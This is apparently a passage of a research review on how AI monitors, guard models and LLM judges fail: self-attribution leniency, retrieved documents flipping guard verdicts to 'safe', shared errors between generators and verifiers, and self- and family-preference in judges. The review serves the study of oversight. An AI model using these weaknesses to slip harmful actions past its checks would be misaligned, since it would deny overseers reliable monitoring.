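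The weights still matter, because ratings usually rose much less when a model rated another model's patch in the previous-turn format than when it rated its own. If the format alone caused the bias, both ratings should have risen equally. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognise their own answers in some way. In a forum post about the paper, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, they add that models showed hardly any extra leniency towards their own code in fresh conversations. The bias in these coding tasks thus seems to require both a model's own output and a conversation that presents that output as the model's own.

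In the comments on the post, one reader asked how much of the effect comes from the lead-up to the action and how much from the rated text appearing twice in the context. The published comparisons do not settle this. Another commenter, who works on confessions, a method in which a model reports on its own conduct after answering, took the results to mean that models do go easier on themselves in that format.

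A fresh conversation can't fix gaps in ability that the generator and the judge share. The AUROC of 0.99 implies that such gaps were rare in this set of bugs. This score is surprisingly high for a model judging patches it had just got wrong. A commenter on the post wondered whether the dataset was easy or the ratings carried little information. On harder problems, the same change of format might help much less.

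All of these ratings came from models prompted to write out a score. An activation probe can't be moved to a fresh conversation, and the experiment doesn't show whether a probe's score would also fall when the action appears in the model's own turn.

### Telling a model that it wrote something

In fresh conversations, Khullar and colleagues told a model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of ten across these prompts. The patch's position in the conversation had a much larger effect than any statement about who wrote it.

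Two later studies found larger effects of stated authorship in other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) measured how often models abandoned an answer after reading an argument against it. The same argument appeared either anonymously or with a clause saying the model had produced it in an earlier session. The clause raised the share of abandoned answers for every model, by 7.1 percentage points on average. Within the Qwen family, the increase was 18.7 points for a model with 4 billion weights but only 2.9 for one with 35 billion.

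*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) examined models' moral judgements. Models switched to a position they had not preferred far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement than when it attributed the same position to someone else. The effect depended on the word "your". It was large in older models and much smaller in newer ones.

Neither study asked models to rate safety, and a model that changes its answer after a reminder of its earlier view is doing something different from failing to see a risk. But given these results, it is unsafe to assume that telling a model who wrote a text is harmless in general, particularly with small models. Developers who build a self-review step can leave the author's name out of the prompt without losing anything.

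### Errors in the model's own turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a related effect in reasoning problems. For the same question, Tsui put the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. The model replied to the message in the first case and continued writing after the error in the second.

Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

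1 − P(correct answer, given the error in the model's turn) / P(correct answer, given the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's message. A drop from 60% to 30% of answers correct, for example, is a blind spot of 50%. The average across 14 openly available models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The models could often correct the same errors in a user's message, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

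The test sets contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and 448 solutions in which a language model had made a genuine mistake. Tsui found a similar average, 62.8%, on tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

These figures come from errors that Tsui placed in the model's turn, and Tsui warns that the figures do not estimate how often models in use fail to correct themselves. In a separate test, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and presented them in a user's message, and the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, since a model may miss an error it could have found.

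Moving these real errors to the user's message still left about nine in ten uncorrected. Some of those failures may reflect gaps in ability that no change of context would fix, though an explicit request to check the answer might have revealed more of the errors. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged much better in a fresh conversation, but they asked directly for a rating and used a different kind of problem. How much a fresh conversation helps self-review therefore depends on why the generator failed.

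Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common training datasets, the median example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained between 30 and 170 such words, except in one small dataset where the median was also zero. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Appending "Wait" to the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

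Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that longer reasoning did not reduce self-attribution bias, because the two studies varied and measured different things. Tsui compared models with different training and measured whether they corrected an error as they went on, while Khullar and colleagues changed the reasoning budget of one model and measured how it rated a finished action. A model may learn to correct a calculation while it is still working on it and still rate an action it has already taken too leniently.

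Tsui also looked for the effect inside two models with 7 to 8 billion weights, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. For each problem, Tsui recorded the activations h at the last token of the error in both versions, and averaged the difference over N problems:

d = (1/N) Σ (h with the error in the model's turn − h with the error in the user's message).

Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. When the errors were in the model's own turn, subtracting a multiple of d from the activations at one layer made the model correct more of them. A random direction of the same size mostly had little effect. The direction also worked on datasets other than the one Tsui used to compute it, so it seems to represent the role of the text rather than the particular problem. The word "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work largely through a different mechanism.

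Tsui's experiment is relevant to classifiers built inside the generator because it shows that the activations for identical words depend on whose turn the words are in. A probe trained on harmful text in users' messages could score the same text differently in the model's turn. That would depend on how closely the probe's weights align with d, and Tsui did not test safety probes. Text in the model's turn always comes later, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from that of position in the conversation. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role.

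### Reviewing work in a fresh session

If the conversation makes a model lenient, the model should find more errors when it reviews the finished work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

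In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, precision is the share of its reported problems that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
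| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests), but its advantage over a single review in the old session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The fresh reviewer found slightly fewer errors and raised fewer false alarms. That is not an improvement for a safety classifier, where missing a case is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Both reviewers missed more than 70% of the errors.

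In the first version of the paper, Song reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. A later audit found that in one of the same-session runs, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song could no longer confirm that these were unedited model output and excluded the run. With the run included, the fresh session's advantage over a single same-session review would have been significant (p = 0.043). The fresh session came first in only one of the three runs.

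Another problem is that the fresh sessions produced reviews in English, while the old sessions produced them in Korean, the language of the work itself. English may have helped the reviewer reason, but the scoring program looked for matching words in Korean descriptions and may have scored the English reviews too low. Song acknowledges that the net effect could have raised or lowered the fresh sessions' scores.

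Song's weak result may be consistent with the large effect that Khullar and colleagues found in their coding experiments. Song inserted the errors into the finished work, so the model was not reviewing its own mistakes, and self-attribution bias is weaker for material that a model did not write. Song's model also had to search a long document for five defects, rather than rate one patch. But Song's experiment is closer to how programmers ask for a review, and it doesn't establish that a fresh session finds more errors than a single review in the original session.

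A developer who runs the reviewer in a fresh session must still decide what to show it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave reviewers from other companies either the finished work alone or the work with the original request. Withholding the request raised F1 by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points for two Gemini 2.5 models and lowered it by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the pattern changes depending on how failed sessions are treated. The results therefore give developers little reason to withhold the request as a rule.

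A safety classifier can miss harmful actions when it doesn't see their context. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* includes 24 scenarios in which a change in the state of the world makes a normally safe action harmful. Llama Guard 4, which received only the action, caught none of the 24. A general language model that received both the action and the current state caught all of them and raised no false alarms. This gap is closer to an upper bound than an estimate for real systems. The scenarios were few, the actions were high-level moral choices instead of concrete commands, and the right answer depended on trusting information in the scenario, some of which a cautious classifier ought to question.

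The self-review experiments therefore support removing only the presentation of the action as the judge's own, rather than hiding the whole of the old conversation.

### Harmless documents and separate guard models

A separate guard model isn't shown the action as its own, so self-attribution bias shouldn't arise. But irrelevant text can still change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tested this for retrieval-augmented generation, where a system adds retrieved documents to the user's query.

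The researchers tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters. They also tested OpenAI's two openly available GPT-oss models, which have 20 and 120 billion parameters and were prompted to act as guards. Each of the five guards judged 6,795 harmful queries from seven public collections, first alone and then with five English Wikipedia passages that a search program had selected as relevant.

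On average, the guards changed their verdicts on 10.9% of the queries, with rates ranging from 3% to 24%. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24% of queries, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse. Multiplying these rates shows that, in about 22% of the whole set, the documents caused it to miss harmful queries it would otherwise have caught. In only about 2% of the set, they caused it to catch harmful queries it would otherwise have missed.

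The researchers then tested the guards on answers. Eight language models produced 54,179 answers to the queries with documents attached. Each guard judged every answer twice, once with the plain query and once with the query and documents. On average, 8.4% of the verdicts changed, ranging from 5% to 15%. No one had labelled all these answers as safe or unsafe, so the researchers checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% of those were for the worse.

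Guards that were stable on queries were not necessarily stable on answers, so a developer can't infer one from the other. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five on queries but the least stable on answers. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on answers.

The verdicts mostly changed to "safe". The researchers repeated the query test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound dangerous and that guards often block by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts changed, but this time two thirds of the changes were corrections. Adding a few pages of Wikipedia tended to remove both false alarms on harmless queries and correct alarms on harmful ones. The researchers suggest that guards may associate informative prose with safety, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complicated. A developer who measured only false alarms would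 conclude that the documents had improved the guard.

#### Number and relevance of documents

One document was enough to cause much of the instability, and adding more raised the flip rate only a little for most guards. When GPT-oss-20B judged answers, for example, the rate rose from 12.4% with one document to 15.5% with eight. Input length is therefore probably not the main cause. But the number of documents did affect the direction of the changes. On harmful queries, 55.1% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts were for the worse with one document, compared with 94.7% with ten.

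The relevance of the passages had a modest effect that differed between guards. When the researchers replaced relevant passages with random ones, three of the five guards became more stable on queries, while Llama Guard 4 became less stable and Llama Guard 2 slightly less stable. On answers, random passages lowered the flip rate by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every guard except GPT-oss-120B. Using a different search program also lowered flip rates in most cases, but many flips remained.

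The flip rate also depended on which model wrote the answer. Answers by Gemma 7B caused the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B, which the researchers could not explain. Testing a guard on one generator's answers may therefore not predict how stable the guard will be on another's.

#### Attempted remedies

The researchers tried two general remedies. The first, letting GPT-oss-120B reason longer before giving a verdict, reduced the flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on answers. The smaller GPT-oss model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases, so they left it out of the comparison.

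The second was a prompt that warned the guard about retrieved documents and told it to ignore them. This lowered the flip rate for three of the five guards on queries and for all five on answers. But for four of the five guards on queries, a larger share of the remaining flips were for the worse. Telling a model to ignore a text evidently does not work as well as keeping it out of the input. Retrieved documents are relatively easy to keep out because the system adds them itself and can therefore identify them.

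Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, propose changing what the guard computes. They argue that training a guard to predict a single verdict word lets it rely on a few striking words and makes its verdict depend on where those words stand. In one of their examples, moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request is enough to reverse a verdict. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well each label explains the text under judgement:

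s = log P(answer, given the prompt and "unsafe") − log P(answer, given the prompt and "safe").

A positive score means "unsafe". The guard hides parts of the answer and estimates these probabilities from how well it can fill them in. Since the score covers the words of the answer and uses the prompt only as background, an alarming prompt should influence the verdict less. Lek and colleagues report that their guard relies less on the prompt when judging answers and has the highest average F1 of the guards they compared on seven test sets. The prompt still affects both probabilities, so this design reduces the prompt's influence without removing it.

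Guards and judges with tools can be biased as well. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested agents that inspect another agent's work and environment before judging whether it succeeded. Adding a note with the result of an earlier screening changed the judges' verdicts, even though the note was worded to have no bearing on the correct verdict and they could check the facts themselves. Simple countermeasures did not reliably prevent this. The researchers attribute the effect to deference to a confident authority, not a lack of information. The judges rated task success, not safety, but a coding agent's transcript could easily contain a similar note, such as a comment claiming that someone has already reviewed a command.

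### Whether the same documents sway the generator

The retrieval study shows that separate guard models have contextual biases of their own, but not that they share those biases with the generator. The researchers generated answers only with documents attached, so they had no answers without documents for comparison.

An earlier study of generators, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), found that Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful queries without retrieval, but to 7.9% when it had received safe documents. Of all its unsafe answers with retrieval, 81.8% followed safe documents. The later guard study deliberately used the same search method and also drew its passages from Wikipedia, so the two studies added very similar text to the input.

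*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) compared five openly available generator models under four conditions: no documents, random safe documents, documents related to the harmful request but without the answer, and a document that contained the answer. This design removes differences in search quality. Harmless documents again made answers less safe, but only for some of the models.

Together, these studies show that the same kind of harmless text can make a generator more likely to answer and a separate guard less likely to flag a problem. They don't show how often both happen on the same query. If they often do, the conditional miss rate could be far higher than the average flip rate of 8% to 11% suggests.

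To find out, researchers would need to run the generator and the guard on the same queries, with and without the same documents, and count how often the documents changed both outcomes.

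## Experiments that change who checks whom

The experiments on context mostly changed the conversation around the content while keeping the same judge. Other experiments give the same judging prompt to different judges, which may be the model that wrote the answer, another model from its family, or a model from a different family. These comparisons can show whether a checker is worse at catching a generator's mistakes when the two share weights or a common origin.

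None of the main studies asked a model for a safety judgement. Most of the tasks, such as mathematics problems and exam questions, have right answers, so researchers can count a judge's mistakes exactly. But the context hardly varies, so the results are better evidence about shared gaps in ability (the term Cov(m_A, m_B) in the theory of joint failure) than about text that influences both components.

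### Verifier gain

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering 37 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on nine benchmarks. Each model acted both as a solver, which answers a problem, and as a verifier, which accepts or rejects an answer. Every verifier judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

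The verifier had no answer key and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It received the problem and the solver's response in a new prompt, which described the response as a student's answer, so self-attribution bias should have had little effect even when a model judged its own work.

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right. A verifier that accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. About 82% of the accepted answers are right, so the gain is about 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, it accepts 32 wrong answers, and the gain falls to about 3 points.

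A verifier's conditional miss rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Lu and colleagues call this the false-positive rate because "correct" is the positive verdict in their experiment. For a safety classifier, the same mistake is a false negative.

A verifier's accuracy can be misleading. A verifier that accepts every answer from a solver with 90% accuracy is itself right 90% of the time, but its verifier gain is zero. To check this measure, Lu and colleagues ran 144 solver-verifier pairs in which the solver produced new answers until the verifier accepted one. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better when the solver had up to ten attempts than when it had up to three.

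### Results within and across families

The main results come from 21 post-trained models, meaning models trained further after pretraining. Gain was smallest when models verified their own answers and largest when they verified answers from other model families. More accurate solvers were generally more accurate verifiers. But compared with less accurate solvers, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families.

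Lu and colleagues also compared base models from two Qwen families with their post-trained versions. Post-training improved the solvers by an average of 8.2% in the Qwen 2.5 family and 35.4% in the Qwen 3 family. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-verification, but it made them better at verifying answers from other model families.

To measure similarity, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical vectors and compared them. This gave 108 pairs of models from different families and 24 from the same family. The more similar the solver and verifier, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Gain fell significantly as similarity rose across families, but gain within families was too small to show a clear trend.

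A second measure of similarity used the probability that the verifier assigned to the solver's text. Across families, the fitted slope against this measure was +0.459 for wrong answers accepted and −0.183 for gain. Within families, the slopes were +0.238 and +0.043, so gain did not fall as similarity rose.

Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over different solvers in each category, which weakens these comparisons. When a strong model verifies itself, the solver is also strong, which leaves little room for improvement. The verifier in the first example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, has a gain of 22 points with a solver that is right 60% of the time, but only about 3 points with one that is right 95% of the time. Its conditional miss rate is the same in both cases.

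A strong verifier's average across other families includes weaker solvers, whose answers leave more room for improvement. This may explain part of the advantage that strong models showed in verifying other families. The share of wrong answers accepted isn't limited by the solver's strength in this way, but the few mistakes a strong solver still makes are probably harder to spot. Giving the same answers to different verifiers would be a cleaner comparison.

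The family labels are also imprecise. The models labelled DeepSeek are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its own reasoning model, so some pairs counted as cross-family have a common origin. If a common origin makes verification worse, these pairs would make the advantage of using another family look smaller than it is. The experiment can't separate the effect of a shared base model from that of similar later training.

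Gain was also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for tests of factual knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. Some safety judgements probably resemble the knowledge tests more than the puzzles. Recognising a dangerous chemical procedure, for example, requires some knowledge of chemistry.

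### Reasoning models that have already checked their work

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason the strongest models gain so little from self-verification. Models trained to reason often check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model may find few remaining errors. To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". These appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen 3 models and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

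Earlier checks could also explain why strong models accept so many of their own wrong answers. The mistakes left after a model checks its work are the ones it tends to miss, so it will probably miss them again even if it has no bias towards its own reasoning. Knight and Leveson offered a similar explanation for the faults shared by the programs in their study, which had already been tested.

The evidence for this explanation is limited. A keyword such as "wait" doesn't show that a model found a mistake, and the comparison covers only four model families, which differ in many ways besides how often they check their work. Comparing base and post-trained Qwen models has the same problem, because post-training changes many things at once. Earlier checks also don't directly explain why a verifier accepts more wrong answers from a different model that resembles it, though models with similar training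 may miss the same mistakes.

If a verifier misses a mistake because it favours its own style of reasoning, rewriting the answer in another style might help. If it lacks the ability to detect the mistake, rewriting won't help, and the developer needs a verifier with different weaknesses.

### Self-checks as a measure of confidence

A self-check that isn't reliable on every answer can still help a system decide which answers to give and which to withhold. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions.

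The model first chose the option whose words it assigned the highest probability. A second prompt then asked it whether that answer was correct, and the probability of "True" relative to "False" served as its confidence. Phalod compared this self-check with two scores that require no second prompt: the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in an answer.

The table shows how well each score ranks right answers above wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

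| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

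On the science questions, the self-check worked well for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. If the larger Qwen model withheld its least confident answers to keep errors at 10%, it could answer 46% of the questions using the self-check, 33% using the sum and under 1% using the average.

On the misconceptions, the sum was better than the self-check for every model. TinyLlama's self-check had an AUROC of 0.363, so it usually gave a wrong answer more confidence than a right one. The wording of the second prompt also mattered more. Asking the smaller Qwen model to audit the answer raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620.

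The difference may arise because a model can notice a slip in its reasoning but will again endorse a misconception it has learned as fact. Phalod offers this as an interpretation, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The comparison with the sum is also imperfect, because that score sometimes selects a different answer.

The DeepSeek model's result shows little about reasoning models in general. The test scored fixed options without letting the model reason, and the model got only 27.8% of the science questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In many of these tests, the scores already available from the first pass were as good as the self-check or better, so a developer considering a self-check should compare the two.

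### Earned preference and bias

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly to text from others. A model's preference for its own answers isn't necessarily a bias, because a strong model's answers may be better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two possibilities using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The prompt didn't say who had written each answer, and each judge saw every pair in both orders.

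When exactly one of the two answers was right, the strong models were usually correct to prefer their own. When Qwen 2.5 72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics problems, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time on those problems and 73% of the time on factual questions. The larger models tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often than the smaller models did.

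Both findings can be true because strong models are seldom wrong when the other model is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 1,000 questions where exactly one of the two is right, and its own is right on 950. It prefers its own answer in 940 of those 950 cases and in 43 of the other 50. Then 96% of its preferences for its own answers are correct, but it prefers its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer is wrong. The second figure is much closer to a conditional miss rate, and an average over all comparisons would obscure it.

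An 86% rate of backing its own mistakes still doesn't prove that the judge favours itself. If it couldn't solve a problem, it might prefer the same wrong answer from anyone. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong or inferior answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question. They then calculated

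Δ = P(judge prefers its own worse answer) − P(judge prefers another model's worse answer),

with the same better answer as the alternative in both cases. If a judge has no special preference for its own work, Δ should be about zero.

They applied this control to four earlier experimental designs, including that of Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. With the control, 44% of the experiments showed either no bias towards the judge's own answers or a bias against them.

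Some self-preference remained, however. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, three other models voted on which answer was better. The control reduced self-preference from 37.6% to 4.9 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 11.9 points for Qwen 2.5 32B. It eliminated self-preference in the three smallest Qwen models. The remaining bias therefore grew with model size in this family and on this task.

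The experiment isolates a judge's preference for its own output, but can't rule out a preference for similar answers in general, because the control may remove that too. Two models that get a question wrong may give the same wrong answer, especially on a multiple-choice test. If a judge favours reasoning like its own, it may favour both answers equally, and Δ will be near zero.

The mathematics results are most relevant to safety when a generator fails because it lacks ability. If an attack has only made the generator more likely to comply, the same model could judge much better in a fresh conversation than the 86% figure suggests.

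Making the judge reason before it decides also has uncertain benefits. Chen and colleagues found that judges backed fewer of their own mistakes when they wrote out their reasoning, and that models trained to reason at length backed fewer still. The second comparison changed the judge's training as well as the amount of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that written reasoning reduced self-preference once they controlled for the difficulty of the questions.

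For tasks without a single right answer, researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings of 5,364 answers, which nine models had written to 596 prompts. The same nine models also rated the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. In simplified form, their statistical model is

judge's rating = a + b·(human rating) + γ·(1 if the answer is the judge's own) + λ·(1 if a relative wrote it) + error.

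The constants a and b account for how lenient a judge is and how closely its scores follow the human ratings. γ is self-bias, the extra score a judge gives its own answers, and λ is family-bias, the extra score it gives the answers of related models.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings could explain, and GPT and Claude models also favoured other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral models showed no such favouritism towards their families, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The self-bias was around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but this was about as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

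The method assumes that human ratings measure quality fairly. If judges and humans prefer different styles, some of that difference could look like self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues also left out potentially harmful prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a judge is more lenient towards its own harmful answers.

### Judges that favour similar models

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions. The judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each written answer was right. A multiple-choice version of the questions was used to measure each model's accuracy and how much more often than chance each pair of models made the same mistakes.

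Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy could explain much of this correlation, because strong judges tend to resemble other strong models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant.

In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to be right, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

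Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge that compares each answer with its own would produce the same pattern. If it makes the same mistake as another model, it will mark that model's answer as correct, even if it detects nothing about which model wrote it. A generator and its classifier would still fail together in this case, and hiding the source of the answer wouldn't prevent it.

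The study that comes closest to holding the answers fixed while changing the judge is by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and collected 9,312 judgements on 194 prompts. No judge rated its own output, so any preference had to come from the family. For each family f, they calculated

lift(f) = support for f from its own family's judge − average support for f from the other three judges.

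After correcting for how the other judges rated each family's answers, the lift was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Comparing only a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have mixed bias with quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 16.0 points and the Yi judge showed almost no bias, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

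Familiar text may explain part of this. Judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the family effect shrank by 61%. They describe this as an association, not proof that familiarity causes the preference. They had no answer key, but controlling for human judgements of quality on a subset of answers did not reduce the effect.

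The order of the two answers had a much larger effect than the family. In 55.4% of pairs, the judge changed its choice when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Order doesn't alter the quality of either answer, so this is a contextual bias, and it occurred in judges that had not written the answers.

A dissimilar verifier can also be worse if it has had little training on the generator's kind of output. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* found that a general external reward model, which scores answers, brought only marginal gains for a model with specialised training in reasoning. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the generator's answers and those the reward model was trained on. A model trained both to answer problems and to verify its own answers could improve its results without an external verifier. Lu and colleagues tested general-purpose models that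 they had only prompted to verify, so training might correct some of the weakness in self-verification without a second set of weights.

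## Surveys of shared errors, and what a common base model passes on

Experiments on verification cover a few dozen models at most, while surveys can compare hundreds because they reuse models' existing answers to the same questions. Surveys show how often models from different companies make the same errors, which roughly indicates how much independence a developer gains by choosing a guard model from another family.

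### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used three datasets, two of them from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

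| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Chance agreement is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every Hugging Face pair and 97.5% of the Helm pairs agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much more two models agree when they have something in common. The last row below adds up the three coefficients that involve accuracy, for a pair of models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

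| Pair of models | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, how often two models choose the same wrong answer depends far more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. Two strong models from rival companies share wrong answers more often than two average models from one company.

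These categories are only a rough guide to common origin. Two models can have the same architecture, or network design, but separately trained weights. Models from different companies may also have a common origin. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A guard model from another company may therefore be more closely related to the generator than it appears.

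The agreement rate is not a conditional miss rate either, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens. A safety classifier usually chooses between two verdicts, and in that case two classifiers that are both wrong always agree. The survey is good evidence that models go wrong in similar ways, but it doesn't provide a value of r for the joint failure formula.

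### Similarity corrected for accuracy

Raw agreement between two models rises with their accuracy, because both will be right on most questions. Goel and colleagues correct for this in the similarity measure behind their study of judges. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and define it as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models with the given accuracies would agree if their answers were independent and each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than this, and the maximum is 1.

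Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and give the same answer on 80% of the questions. Independent models with that accuracy would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3% and κ is 0.42. Suppose two weaker models, each right half the time, also give the same answer on 80% of the questions. Their chance agreement is only 33.3%, so κ is 0.70, and the weaker pair is much more alike even though raw agreement is the same.

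The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Observed agreement on a question is the chance that two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If one model splits 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits 51 to 49, they agree about half the time, whereas comparing only their top answers would count as a disagreement.

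When there are only two possible answers and no probabilities are used, κ depends only on how often the two models are right or wrong together. If they also fail equally often, κ equals the error correlation r. A developer could therefore calculate κ for a generator and its safety classifier by recording whether each one failed on each harmful request.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy to find out how similarity changes with capability. They compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, which reduced the chance of comparing a model with its descendant. Average similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both test collections and within individual subjects. In a preliminary analysis, question difficulty explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions,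 and a different network architecture did not seem to make models much less similar.

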